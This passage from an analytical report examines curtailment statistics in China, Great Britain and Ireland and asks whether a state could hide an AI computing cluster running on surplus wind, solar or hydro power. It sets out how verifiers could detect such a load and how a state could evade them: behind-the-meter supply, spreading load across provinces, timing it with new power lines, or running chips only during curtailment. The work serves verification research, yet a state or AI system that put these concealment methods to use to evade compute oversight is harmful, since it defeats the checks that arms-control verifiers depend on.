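The narrow official definition is the best-supported explanation for the gap between China's official and independent curtailment figures, because it can produce a large gap even if every plant reports honestly. In the earlier hypothetical wind farm example, the broad definition gave a curtailment rate about two and a half times the narrow one, similar to the ratio between the independent and official figures.

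The definition could also explain why the gap has grown. New pricing rules have moved existing wind and solar plants from selling to the grid company at a fixed price to selling on the market. As plants have to sell more electricity on the market, officials can classify more of their lost output as a market loss. No published source breaks down the excluded losses by cause, so nobody outside the government can check whether they add up to about 240 TWh.

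Gaps in reporting probably contribute as well. Myllyvirta mentions them as a second cause but does not say where they are. Distributed solar is one possibility, since China added 112 GW of it in the first half of 2025, more than it added in utility-scale solar. If a local grid operator tells owners of rooftop solar to switch off at noon, the lost electricity may not appear in any official total, but nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

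The evidence for falsification is much weaker. Traders and plant owners have long said that real curtailment is higher than the published rate, but a narrow definition would also explain that gap. Neither Myllyvirta nor Qin and Shearer accuse officials of inventing numbers. The official solar rate has almost tripled in two years, and the Japan Times reported in 2025 that the rates for Tibet, Xinjiang and Qinghai were well above the 10% limit. Officials who were changing the numbers to hide the problem would be unlikely to have allowed the publication of these rates.

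Some plants or provinces may still have submitted false returns. Checking this would require individual plants' returns and independent measurements of wind and output at the same sites. It would also be suspicious if several provinces reported curtailment just under 10% month after month, but the NEA has stopped publishing the series that would show this.

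## How other countries report curtailment

Outsiders can check Great Britain's curtailment rate against records from individual plants, which they cannot do for China. Journalists have used the British records to show that many wind farms overstated what they could have produced. England, Scotland and Wales share one grid, run by the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO), which replaced National Grid ESO in 2024. Northern Ireland shares an electricity market with the Republic of Ireland, with SONI as the operator in the north and EirGrid in the south.

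| | Great Britain | Ireland and Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Curtailed wind, 2025 | About 10 TWh | 2.14 TWh |
| Share of available wind | About 10% | 13.4% |
| Estimate of potential output | Each wind farm's own forecast | Operators' estimate, by a published method |
| Public detail | Each large plant, every half-hour | Monthly totals |
| Left out | Plants that switch themselves off, and many small plants | Output lost while a plant helps to steady the grid's frequency |
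| Payment to the wind farm | Yes | None in the balancing market for existing plants |

The British total comes from *Curtailed renewables in GB and Ireland 2025*, an analysis by the energy data company Montel, and includes less than 0.01 TWh of solar. The British rate is a rough calculation based on NESO's *Britain's Energy Explained*, which puts wind at 29.7% of 288 TWh in 2025, or about 86 TWh. Adding the curtailed energy gives about 96 TWh that wind farms could have delivered.

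The national rate averages over a large regional difference. Montel finds that 98% of the curtailed electricity came from Scotland, which has many wind farms, few customers and too few power lines to England. Northern Scotland lost 8.8 TWh, or 39% of its available wind energy, and more than half in some months. Modo Energy (2026), a market analysis firm, reports losses for individual plants. The Seagreen wind farm lost 2.7 TWh, as much as 237,000 H100s use in a year, and the three most curtailed farms together lost 5.8 TWh.

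pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* gives an official figure of 13.5 TWh for the actions NESO took to relieve overloaded lines in the 2024–25 financial year. Montel's figures imply only about 8 TWh of curtailment in calendar year 2024. The periods differ, and NESO's figure counts actions to relieve the network rather than lost wind output.

### Constraint and curtailment in Ireland

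Irish statistics use the word "curtailment" more narrowly than most. EirGrid's *Annual Renewable Energy Constraint and Curtailment Report 2025* (2026) calls all lost output "dispatch-down". It reserves "curtailment" for cuts that protect the whole system, such as those made to limit the share of power from wind, solar and other sources that lack the heavy spinning generators of conventional plants. It calls a cut caused by a local bottleneck a "constraint".

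On the island of Ireland in 2025, 8.9% of available wind energy was lost to constraints and 4.5% to curtailment. The combined rate was 11.4% in the Republic and 22.0% in Northern Ireland. An analyst who compared only Ireland's "curtailment" with another country's total would miss two thirds of the loss.

Each controllable wind and solar farm receives a monthly report that gives a reason code for each cut. The farm can compare the report with time-stamped instructions from the control room. The operators also publish monthly totals and a guide that explains the method with worked examples. China does not publish such a breakdown.

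Montel's separate analysis comes fairly close to the official Irish figures. It finds that Northern Ireland lost 24% of its wind energy, against EirGrid's 22%, and that solar plants in the Republic lost 149 GWh, against EirGrid's 160 GWh. They disagree more about why Northern Ireland has improved since 2024. Montel credits much of the improvement to a new cable between Wales and the Republic, while EirGrid points mainly to the long breakdown of a large conventional generator. Outsiders seem able to reproduce the amount of lost electricity more easily than they can explain the losses.

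Existing Irish wind farms have less reason than British ones to exaggerate what they could have produced. Market rules price their reductions at zero, so they earn nothing in the balancing market when the operator reduces their output. Montel expected a rule change in 2026 to make newer plants compete on price, which would tie payments to estimates of what those plants could have produced.

### Paying British wind farms by their own forecasts

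A British wind farm in the balancing market tells NESO how much it expects to produce in each half-hour, and this forecast becomes final an hour before delivery. If the lines are full, NESO tells the farm to produce less and pays it for the difference between the forecast and the new level. For most of the farms, the payment roughly replaces the subsidy they would have earned on the lost generation.

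This calculation uses a forecast in place of potential output, and the party that makes the forecast also receives the payment. Suppose a farm could produce 80 MWh in a half-hour but forecasts 100 MWh, and NESO tells it to produce 30 MWh. The farm loses 50 MWh, but NESO pays it for 70 MWh. Overstating output by 25% therefore raises recorded curtailment by 40%. At about £36 per MWh, the average implied by Montel's 2025 totals of £363 million for 10 TWh, the farm would gain roughly £720 in that half-hour.

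Bloomberg reporters investigated after a tip about the data behind these payments, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). They analysed 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023. For each wind farm, they compared forecasts with actual production when nobody had told it to cut back. Energy Voice reports that 40 of the 121 farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. If the 40 farms overstated their output as much when curtailed, customers overpaid by about £51 million.

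Angus MacNeil, who chaired the House of Commons energy committee, complained that the system had "no checking mechanism", according to AGCC's *Ofgem opens investigation into windfarm behaviour*. But the reporters had just done such a check using market records, though some of the payments were years old by then.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, opened an inquiry into the forecasts in February 2024. It does not appear to have published a finding against any wind farm for overstating them. Its best-known cases concern prices. British rules bar generators from exploiting a bottleneck by charging too much to reduce their output. The Dorenell wind farm paid £5.53 million for breaking this rule, and Beatrice paid £33.14 million.

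These penalties were for excessive prices, though press reports can give the impression that they were for exaggerated forecasts, because Bloomberg had found those at both farms. Energy Voice reports that Bloomberg's analysis put the overstatement at around 26% for Dorenell. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* puts it at 6–10% for Beatrice over an 11-month period. An excessive price raises the bill without exaggerating the lost output, but it may change which plants lose output. Ofgem thought it possible that Beatrice's pricing had sometimes led the operator to turn the farm down before fossil-fuel plants.

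A third case, against the 900 MW Moray East wind farm, is also about prices. offshoreWIND.biz (2025) reported it in April 2025. Ofgem's *Investigation into Moray Offshore Windfarm (East) Limited's compliance with the TCLC* states that opening the case does not imply any finding of guilt.

### Testing the forecasts

The grid operator addressed the forecasts separately in an open letter. National Grid ESO's *2-Step process to improve Physical Notification inaccuracies* (2024) cited "widespread evidence" of inaccurate forecasts and said that the problem was growing steadily worse and more expensive. National Grid ESO's *PN Inaccuracy* (2024) explains that only the regulator could take enforcement action and that the charge for inaccurate information was £0 per MWh, so the operator had little power to punish anyone. The operator would not name the worst forecasters, but the data were available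 to anyone through Elexon, the company that calculates what market participants owe each other.

NESO now tests each wind farm's forecasts in two ways. The net error adds up a month's errors and lets overestimates cancel underestimates, so it shows whether the forecasts are persistently too high or too low. The absolute error adds up the size of each error, regardless of direction. A farm that forecasts 10 MWh too much in one half-hour and 10 MWh too little in the next has a net error of zero but an absolute error of 20 MWh.

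NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026), a draft for consultation, reports that the average net error fell from 6.95% of available capacity in 2023 to 3.36% in 2025, and the average absolute error from 14.03% to 9.10%. NESO began formal monitoring only in March 2025, so part of the improvement came earlier, after the press reports and the operator's first warnings. The draft would extend the tests to other kinds of power plant and have NESO publish each plant's errors every month.

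The tests still leave room for exaggeration. NESO accepts a net error of up to 3% of available capacity. A 100 MW wind farm that produces 30 MW on average could forecast 33 MW and pass, even though that overstates its output by 10%, Bloomberg's threshold for counting a farm among the 40.

A harder problem is that the draft appears to exclude half-hours in which NESO instructed the farm, which is when the forecast determines a payment. A farm that exaggerated only when it expected to be curtailed could therefore pass every test. Scottish farms can often predict curtailment, since Modo Energy finds that two important bottlenecks restricted flows for 42% and 34% of 2025. Bloomberg's estimate of £51 million has the same weakness, because it assumes that farms exaggerated equally whether or not NESO had instructed them.

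Testing the curtailed half-hours requires an estimate from a source other than the farm. NESO already makes its own forecasts, and its *Types of Information Inaccuracies* explains that the control room uses them to judge spare capacity because it does not trust the figures that plants submit.

If curtailed British farms overstated their output by 5%, about 0.5 TWh of the 10 TWh never existed, which is nearly half of what 100,000 H100s use in a year. The error would be larger if NESO had cut the farms only partly. A verifier who accepted the total would overestimate how much surplus electricity a hidden cluster could use. In China, by contrast, reported curtailment is suspected of being too low.

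### Plants that switch themselves off

Wind and solar plants sometimes stop generating without being told to, because selling their electricity would lose money. This is economic curtailment, which Montel calls self-curtailment. It happens mainly on very windy or sunny days, when supply exceeds demand and the wholesale price drops below zero, so producers would have to pay buyers to take their electricity.

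A subsidy changes the price at which a plant stops generating. Suppose a wind farm receives a subsidy of £50 for every MWh it generates. At a market price of minus £20, it still earns £30 per MWh and keeps running. At minus £60, it would lose £10 per MWh, so it stops. Under many newer British contracts, a farm receives no subsidy when prices are negative, so it stops as soon as the price falls below zero.

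British curtailment figures leave out these losses. A wind farm that decides to stop submits a forecast of zero output and then delivers none, so its forecast is accurate. NESO gives no instruction and makes no payment, and the records look the same as on a calm day. Montel can only estimate the amount lost, which it believes reached a record in 2025. EirGrid's definition of curtailment covers electricity that the power system could not use, so it would presumably also exclude a plant that stopped because of the price.

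A verifier has to count economic curtailment, even though a grid operator accounting for its own instructions and costs can reasonably leave it out. AI chips could use electricity nobody wants to buy just as well as output lost to a full power line, and the amounts may become very large. Montel cites NESO scenarios in which British plants voluntarily give up 35–40 TWh a year by 2040, three to four times the curtailment recorded in 2025.

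Other market designs record more of the lost output. For example, when a wind or solar farm in the American Midwest offers 80 MW but sells only 30 MW because of the price, the five-minute market data record the unsold 50 MW.

Market prices offer a partial check where no such record exists. Negative prices could explain why a British wind farm forecast zero output on a windy night. If it repeatedly did so when prices were high, an analyst with weather data would have reason to ask whether the turbines had broken down or were supplying a customer behind the meter.

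### What makes a curtailment figure checkable

The British forecasts were discovered because the records covered individual wind farms in half-hour intervals. National totals could not have identified the 40 farms, and monthly data would have mixed curtailed hours with uncurtailed ones. Publishing the method also helps, because outsiders can repeat the calculation and see when it changes. EirGrid, for example, says that it has used a more accurate method since 2016 and that its earlier figures are only best estimates.

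Catching exaggerated forecasts also requires someone with a reason to check them. A British wind farm gains from a high forecast, but customers pay for it, and traders were among those who told Bloomberg that operators exaggerated. Electricity suppliers have a reason to keep pressing the issue. *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) cites the supplier Octopus Energy's calculation that the cost had reached £1.51 billion by early October. That figure presumably includes replacement power, since payments to wind farms totalled only £363 million in all of 2025.

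These checks would not detect a British wind farm that sent its curtailed output to AI chips behind the meter. The public data would show that the farm's forecast was accurate and that it followed the instruction to curtail, and the farm would still be paid for the curtailment.

Official totals are the easiest data for a government to withdraw, as China did with its monthly provincial rates. A government can also close a public data portal or order a grid operator to stop reporting on individual plants. A published method for calculating curtailment stays public, but the government can adopt a new one that makes later figures impossible to compare with earlier ones.

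Records that companies need in order to pay each other are harder to get rid of. According to a parliamentary answer, *Wind Power* (Shanks, 2025), the British energy department does not hold figures on payments to curtailed wind farms and refers questioners to NESO's reports. If the government closed the public portal, Elexon would still need every plant's metered output to settle accounts, and wind farms and traders would keep their own copies. Newspapers and analysts would still have the data they had already downloaded, though it would gradually go out of date.

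Private copies help a verifier only if their holders dare to share them. British traders could complain to journalists about companies that were overcharging the public. In China, the state owns the main grid company and many of the large generators, and a government hiding an AI cluster could classify a particular wind farm's records. The farm's owner and the grid company might still disagree about how much electricity the farm had lost, but they could settle the dispute without outsiders learning of it.

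## Whether a fall in reported curtailment would reveal the load

When a state switches on a cluster that runs on surplus wind power, less electricity is wasted, but whether official curtailment falls depends on which side of the grid meter the chips are on and who files the curtailment reports. Even when the figure falls, 100,000 H100s would change it by much less than ordinary events do every year.

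### An energy balance

Everything that a group of wind and solar plants could have produced must end up in one of three places:

potential output = delivered output + undisclosed use + true waste

Undisclosed use is electricity that somebody consumes on the plant's side of the meter without reporting it. True waste is output that the weather would have allowed but the plants never generated. This balance follows from the definition of potential output. Neither the Chinese authorities nor the outside analysts publish curtailment in this form.

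Suppose a province's plants could have produced 100 TWh in six months, but delivered 90 TWh and wasted 10 TWh. The state then adds 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW, which use 0.57 TWh over the period. If the chips use only electricity that would otherwise have gone to waste, and the official figure covers all losses, the accounts look like this:

| In TWh | Delivered | Undisclosed use | True waste | Reported curtailment |
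|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cluster | 90.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Chips behind the meter | 90.00 | 0.57 | 9.43 | 10.00 |
| Chips on the public grid | 90.57 | 0 | 9.43 | 9.43 |

If the chips draw power behind the meter, potential output minus deliveries to the grid is still 10 TWh, so the grid company can report the same curtailment without falsifying any figures. Reported curtailment would fall only if the plants reported how much their turbines and panels generated, and a state hiding a cluster would not want them to do that.

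Such a cluster could even make reported curtailment rise, in which case a verifier looking for a fall would miss it. Suppose the plants have surplus power for only a quarter of the six months, but the chips run all the time. The rest of the time, the chips use 0.43 TWh that the plants would otherwise have sold. Deliveries drop to 89.57 TWh, and potential output minus deliveries rises to 10.43 TWh.

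If the electricity crosses the public grid, deliveries rise by 0.57 TWh, curtailment falls by the same amount, and recorded consumption or line losses must rise to match. This assumes that the surplus can reach the cluster. If the power line between the wind farms and the cluster is full, coal plants will probably supply the cluster and curtailment will not change. Qin and Shearer likewise note that not all of the curtailed electricity could have replaced coal power at the right time and place.

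The official Chinese figure might also fall by less than 0.57 TWh, because it leaves out about two thirds of the losses that Qin and Shearer estimate. A cluster that drew on counted and uncounted losses in proportion to their size would lower reported curtailment by 0.19 TWh.

The extra consumption would be hard to notice. China used 5,099.9 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to People's Daily's *三个视角看电力供需新变化* (2026), about 9,000 times as much as the cluster. Officials could accurately record the cluster under internet data services, which used 49.4 TWh in the same six months (Zhitongcaijing, 2026). The cluster would increase that category's consumption by just over 1%.

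If the state is willing to falsify its figures, a verifier cannot rely on a change in reported curtailment or consumption to reveal the load. Officials would have to keep the totals consistent, but adjusting a few entries by half a terawatt-hour is not difficult.

### What an independent estimate measures

CREA's weather-based estimate measures undisclosed use and true waste together and cannot separate them. In the example above, a perfect weather model would give 10 TWh whether or not there was a cluster behind the meter.

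Comparing the independent estimate with the official figure helps only if the plants report honestly. If they report the true curtailment of 9.43 TWh while the model gives 10 TWh, the gap between the two figures widens by 0.57 TWh, but if they report 10 TWh, the gap stays the same. China's actual gap grew from about 167 TWh in the first half of 2025 to about 240 TWh a year later, and the cluster would account for less than 1% of that growth.

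The gap is also far too large for hidden AI computing to explain. The 240 TWh gap averages about 55,000 MW over six months. The average is closer to 60,000 MW if the independent estimate covers fewer plants than the official output figures, as one reading of its 26.1% rate suggests. Even 55,000 MW would power about 42 million H100s, twice the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. If one state owned all of them and each drew as much power as an H100, they would use 5.7 TWh in six months, or 2.4% of the gap.

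Some published estimates would hide a new load. CREA's *China Energy and Emissions Trends* (2026), a monthly briefing, estimates the latest month's solar output by assuming average curtailment from the previous three months, so a cluster that started up in the latest month could not affect the estimate. Ember corrects gaps in the provincial statistics, but moves each province's correction towards the national average because the provincial corrections are erratic. This is reasonable for estimating generation, but it also reduces any anomaly in a single province.

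### How large the change would be

The most favourable case for a verifier is a cluster that runs on the public grid, uses only surplus power, and is in a country that reports its curtailment completely and honestly. The table gives the resulting fall in the curtailment rate over six months, in percentage points.

| Constant load | Electricity used | Province with 100 TWh of potential output | All of China |
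|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW (100,000 H100s) | 0.57 TWh | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 MW (770,000 H100s) | 4.4 TWh | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 1,300 MW (1 million H100s) | 5.7 TWh | 5.7 | 0.4 |

The NEA publishes national rates to one decimal place. A fall of 0.04 points would change the published figure only about four times in ten, when the rate was close enough to a rounding boundary. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the official rate rose by 2.9 points for solar and 2.5 for wind, at least 60 times the effect of the 130 MW cluster. The cluster would only have made those rises slightly smaller.

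The change is easier to find in provincial figures, but these also vary more than national ones. In the official review for 2021, gov.cn's *2021年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2022), some provincial utilisation rates for wind or solar changed by 2.3 to 5.6 points in a year. A province with 100 TWh of potential output in six months is large, since the whole country has about 1,400 TWh by the official figures. In a province with 20 TWh, a 130 MW load would change the rate by 2.8 points. A violator would therefore do better to choose a big province with a lot of curtailment.

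The load would be harder to hide in smaller countries. Tuoi Tre News' *China leads wave of clean power wastage as grids globally hit limits* (2026) gives Reuters figures showing that Australia's main electricity market curtailed 2.93 TWh in the first half of 2026 and Japan curtailed 2.35 TWh. A 130 MW cluster would have used about a fifth of Australia's curtailed power or a quarter of Japan's. But Australian curtailment had risen by 37% in a year, or about 0.8 TWh, which is more than the cluster would have used in those six months.

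### Innocent reasons for a fall

Many ordinary changes reduce curtailment, most by far more than the cluster would. New power lines are the most obvious example. China plans to expand its transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030 and open 15 ultra-high-voltage lines, according to Mynet Finans' *Çin'de yenilenebilir elektrikte kayıp yüzde 49 arttı*. If one line carried 5,000 MW of surplus power half the time over six months, it would move 11 TWh, 19 times what the cluster uses. An analyst who overestimated the line's effect by 5% would therefore miss the cluster.

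Storage has a similar effect. Myllyvirta and Qin report that China added 66.4 GW in 2025. CPNN's *China's new-type energy storage capacity up 61 pct y-o-y by end-June* (2026) reports that additions slowed to 17 GW in the first half of 2026, but that China had 153 GW of "new-type" storage, mainly batteries, by the end of June. That was about 58 GW more than a year earlier. If those 58 GW absorbed surplus power for only one hour a day, they would take in about 10 TWh in six months. The real effect may be smaller, because Myllyvirta finds that storage operators lack incentives to use their equipment fully.

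Coal plants could make even more room for wind and solar. From 2023 to 2025, they had to sign annual contracts for at least 80% of their previous year's generation. Qin and Shearer report that the government cut this minimum to 70% for 2026 and lets provinces go down to 60%. If coal plants gave up 1% of their output to wind and solar, curtailment would fall by 27 TWh in six months, almost 50 times the cluster's use. Myllyvirta cites a simulation of China's 2023 power system in which flexible operation removed nearly all need for curtailment.

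New customers also use some of the surplus. Zhitongcaijing reports that vehicle charging and data services together added 0.9 percentage points to the growth of China's electricity use in the first half of 2026. That is about 44 TWh. Most of these customers are probably in cities far from the large wind bases, but if surplus power met a little over 1% of their new demand, it would lower reported curtailment as much as the cluster would.

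Curtailment can also fall because the same lines have less wind and solar power to carry. China's slump in new solar installations in 2026 and poor weather can both have this effect. According to CREA, unusually weak wind cut wind output in June by 19.7% from a year earlier. In a province whose wind farms normally produce 10 TWh in June, a fall of that size would be 2 TWh, about 20 times what the cluster would use in the month.

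Finally, reported curtailment can fall because officials classify losses differently. In the first half of 2026, moving one twentieth of reported curtailment into the uncounted market losses would have lowered the official figure by 6 TWh. An outsider who saw only the published rate could not tell this from a real fall in curtailment.

### False alarms and missed clusters

A verifier could adjust each province's curtailment rate for known causes and investigate any large unexplained fall. Suppose the verifier monitors 30 provinces, one of which contains a cluster on the public grid and has 100 TWh of potential output over six months. In the other 29, the unexplained change in the rate is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so about two thirds of them end up within 1 point of the expected rate.

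| Fall that triggers an investigation | False alarms every six months | Chance of catching 130 MW | Chance of catching 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 point | 4.6 | 33% | Almost 100% |
| More than 2 points | 0.7 | 8% | 99% |

With the 1-point trigger, the verifier misses the 130 MW cluster two times out of three, and only about one alarm in 15 is genuine. Raising the trigger to 2 points removes most false alarms but makes the verifier almost certain to miss the cluster.

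The encouraging results for 1,000 MW depend on the standard deviation. A value of 2.5 points is closer to the provincial changes in the 2021 review. The verifier would then need a trigger of 5 points to keep false alarms at 0.7, and the chance of detecting 1,000 MW would fall to 40%.

A state that knew about the method could avoid detection by spreading 1,000 MW over five provinces, or by switching the chips on when a new power line opened. A constant load would also be harder to detect after a year, because it would then lower the curtailment rate in both years of any year-on-year comparison.

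### Tests from real cases

China's closure of its bitcoin mines in 2021 looks like a natural experiment. If the mines in Sichuan and Yunnan had been using surplus hydropower, spill should have increased when they left. Instead, China's main rivers wasted less water. The official review for 2021 puts their utilisation rate at 97.9%, up 1.5 points. The rate had also risen in 2020, by 0.73 points to 96.61%, as gov.cn reported at the time, when the miners were still there. (The two reports imply slightly different rates for 2020.)

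The improvement in 2021 is too large for the mines to have had a visible effect. China generated 1,340 TWh of hydropower that year. If the rate covered all that generation, the 1.5-point improvement would be about 20 TWh, ten times the 2 TWh that Yunnan expected to save by cutting off its miners. No comparable figure is available for Sichuan, but if its mines had drawn 3,000 MW through four wet months, they would have used almost 9 TWh, still less than half the improvement.

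There was also less water to waste in 2021. China Yangtze Power, which runs four large dams on the Yangtze, generated 8.2% less that year than in 2020. 格隆匯's *長江電力(600900.SH):2021年度總髮電量約2083.22億千瓦時 同比下降8.20%* attributes this to low inflow and to new dams upstream filling their reservoirs. The largest drop, 12.7%, was at Xiluodu, on the border between Sichuan and Yunnan. Output at the Three Gorges Dam, further downstream, fell from 111.8 to 103.6 TWh, according to Xinhua's *Three Gorges hydropower station generates over 100b kWh of electricity in 2021* (2022).

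Demand for electricity was also high. The Straits Times' *China’s coal power lock-in a sign of green growing pains* (2026) reports that a severe power shortage hit 20 provinces in 2021. Other customers probably took some of the electricity that miners had been buying.

The official figures also match the mines poorly in coverage and timing. Yunnan acted against small and midsize stations, many of which may not be on the main rivers that the national rate covers. It was still cutting off miners in September, after much of the wet season had passed. The following year, 2022, is no better for comparison because Sichuan had a drought that summer. A proper test would need monthly figures for water spilled at the stations that had supplied the mines, and nobody has published these.

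A fall in curtailment is no easier to detect where a large declared load has opened. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, is the obvious place to look, but the NEA stopped publishing monthly provincial curtailment figures two months before the China Mobile facility there began drawing on its dedicated solar farm. The new wind and solar farms should also produce more than the data centres use, so the project as a whole could increase Ningxia's curtailment.

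Chile's case is more encouraging for a verifier. The country added 4 GWh of batteries in 2025, more than doubling its storage, and put most of them beside solar plants. Kostantsa Rangelova, an analyst at Ember, told Reuters that the batteries helped to reduce curtailment, according to Tuoi Tre News. If the batteries charged fully once a day, they would take in an average of 167 MW, slightly more than 100,000 H100s draw. A load of this size can therefore help to reduce curtailment in a small power system. But Rangelova does not say how much of the reduction came from the batteries, and she already knew they existed. An analyst who saw only the fall in curtailment would have had to work out its cause.

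### What plant-level and hourly data would add

A 130 MW cluster running all the time would use 0.04% of China's potential wind and solar output, but a much larger share of a single site's. A 2,000 MW wind base with a capacity factor of 30% could produce 2.6 TWh in six months, and the cluster would use 22% of that.

Hourly data would also show when the electricity went missing. If the cluster is behind the wind base's meter, there could be a calm hour with enough wind for 150 MW in which the base delivers only 20 MW. Curtailment cannot explain the missing 130 MW if the lines have plenty of room and the control room has imposed no limit. In a windy hour, the base could produce 1,500 MW, but the control room limits it to 1,000 MW. The turbines generate 1,130 MW, the chips use 130 MW, and the base delivers the 1,000 MW it was told to.

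A verifier should therefore concentrate on the hours when output is not limited, which curtailment statistics ignore. In those hours, the chips create a constant gap between what the base could produce and what it delivers, because they take 130 MW whether it could produce 150 MW or 900 MW. Broken turbines and errors in the wind estimate also create gaps, but these grow and shrink with the wind, so the difference should be easy to see over a few months. The verifier would need hourly deliveries, the control room's instructions and local weather data. British market records contain the deliveries and instructions for every large plant.

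If the cluster is on the public grid instead, hourly readings from individual substations would be more useful than any curtailment figure. A load of 130 MW is too small to notice in a province's total demand, but it is a large share of what many substations supply.

The state could avoid a constant gap by running the chips behind the meter only when the control room was limiting the wind base, though the chips would stand idle the rest of the time. The base's hourly deliveries would match those of a plant with no hidden load. To find the cluster, the verifier would need readings from a meter on the turbines' side of the chips, which would show 1,130 MW of generation in the windy hour.

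## What other evidence a verifier could use

Without a meter between the turbines and the chips, a verifier has to judge from outside whether a plant produces more than it delivers. Satellites can show where the plants are. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) maps solar installations larger than 10,000 square metres and onshore turbines with rotors of about 47 metres or more, worldwide and every three months from late 2017 to mid-2024. *WINSO* (2026) provides 10,962 sharper images for training software to find both, with 166,473 examples checked by experts. With such maps and weather data, a verifier can estimate potential output without the state's help, but it is much harder to find out what a plant is doing at a particular hour.

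### Signs at the power plant

Solar panels give the clearest sign that supposedly curtailed power is being used. A panel that delivers no electricity turns all the sunlight it absorbs into heat, as *Statistical overview of findings by IR-inspections of PV-plants* explains for panels with a broken connection. A typical panel converts about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, so an idle one has about a quarter more heat to shed than a working one. If a panel normally runs 25 °C hotter than the air, it would run roughly 31 °C hotter when idle. So if the official record lists a plant as curtailed but its panels at noon are only as hot as working panels would be, something is using the electricity.

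In *Relating Aerial Infrared Thermography Defects to Photovoltaic Performance* (2024), Perry, Nguyen and colleagues compared infrared images of 12 American solar sites with the power records for each block of panels. Blocks generally produced no power when the image analysis flagged more than 80% of their panels as disconnected or pointing the wrong way.

Drones and aeroplanes took those images, and the method is proven only at that range. *Frame Conditions for Thermography Inspections of Photovoltaic Plants* (Spataru, 2025) cites an international specification that sets a maximum pixel size of 3 cm. The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres across. A drone needs 5 to 10 hours to survey a 4 MW plant, according to *Review on IR and EL Imaging for PV Field Applications* (2020), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS). At that pace,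 one drone would take at least 625 hours to cover a 500 MW solar farm like the one in Zhongwei.

A satellite might be able to detect an idle solar plant without seeing individual panels, because the panels would be several degrees warmer than when generating, over an area of a few square kilometres. A partial cut would be much harder to see. If the control room reduced a plant's output by a fifth, the panels would warm by only about 1 °C, and IEA PVPS puts the accuracy of inspection cameras at 1 to 2 °C. Panel temperatures also take 5 to 15 minutes to settle after a change in the weather, so a passing cloud could hide the difference.

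Researchers have tried to detect wind turbine movement in satellite images. *Detection of wind turbine motion between satellite bands with convolutional neural networks* (Nahrstedt, Gärtner and Wittmann, 2023) uses images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, the sharpest of which have pixels 10 metres across. The camera records blue, green and red light at slightly different moments, so the shadow of a turning blade shifts from one colour to the next. The software learned to tell images of spinning turbines from images without turbines, but the test gives no error rate for the harder task of telling a spinning turbine from a stopped one. *Site monitoring and activity detection of wind turbines* (Gärtner, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work at the German Environment Agency. The satellites pass over in mid-morning, every few days, so they cannot observe moving shadows at night,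 when wind farms often have surplus power.

Even a perfect motion detector would show only which turbines are turning, not how much power they produce. Suppose the 2,000 MW wind base in the earlier example has 400 turbines, and the control room again limits it to 1,000 MW when it could produce 1,500 MW. If the base complies by stopping turbines, about 267 keep turning. If it also supplies a 130 MW cluster, about 301 keep turning. A verifier using a detector with well-understood errors might notice the extra 34. But operators can also reduce output by angling the blades of every turbine slightly out of the wind, and then all 400 turn whether or not the base supplies the cluster.

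Radar can also help show whether offshore turbines are running, because a working turbine slows the wind behind it and changes the texture of the water. *Asymmetric behaviour of turbulence in the wake of wind farms* (2025) uses radar images with a resolution of 20 metres, fine enough to show the wakes of individual turbines. However, *Long-range near-surface wake signatures of offshore wind farm clusters* (2023) finds that wakes have irregular shapes and unclear edges, and that their strength can depend on how the operator runs the turbines.

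The same radar satellites pass too rarely to follow a plant from hour to hour. *Global Offshore Wind Infrastructure* (Hoeser, Bachofer and Kuenzer, 2026) assembles radar records for 15,606 offshore sites. The typical gap between images is as little as a day in the European Union and 12 days elsewhere. The paper's software labels stages such as construction and operation, and scores 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. These labels would help a verifier date new turbines, but a finished turbine may be idle. The records also cover only offshore sites, and most of China's surplus wind power is far inland.

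Optical satellite images can often show white water below a dam's open spillway, although cloud is common in the wet season. They would show that the dam was spilling, but not how much. In the earlier example of a dam with a 100-metre drop, three turbines are running and the gates release 400 cubic metres per second. Powering a 130 MW cluster would take about 150 cubic metres per second of that through the idle fourth turbine and leave 250 going over the spillway, so white water would be visible with or without the cluster. A gauge downstream would not help, because the same total flow reaches it whether or not the water has passed through a turbine.

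### Signs of the cluster itself

A cluster behind the meter also needs a cable from the plant, transformers to lower the voltage, a building and a way to remove heat. Lines and transformers are normal at a power plant, so a verifier would look for any that lead to a building with no declared purpose. Dated images can show what appeared after the plant was finished, including new roads and parking areas. A verifier can also narrow the search to sites at or near plants with surplus power, since the cluster relies on it.

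Cooling equipment is the main outward difference between a data centre and other buildings, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but it becomes less distinctive as the cluster shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible from outside | How unusual it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres, 3% have a cooling tower |
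| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. The figure comes from a small test of satellite images by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence of a limit, because software that finds half of such sites would miss all four about one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis and that intelligence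 agencies may do better.

Deliberate concealment weakens all these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. They add that the uncertainty is large because few people have studied active concealment. A search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence against an open violation than against a secret one.

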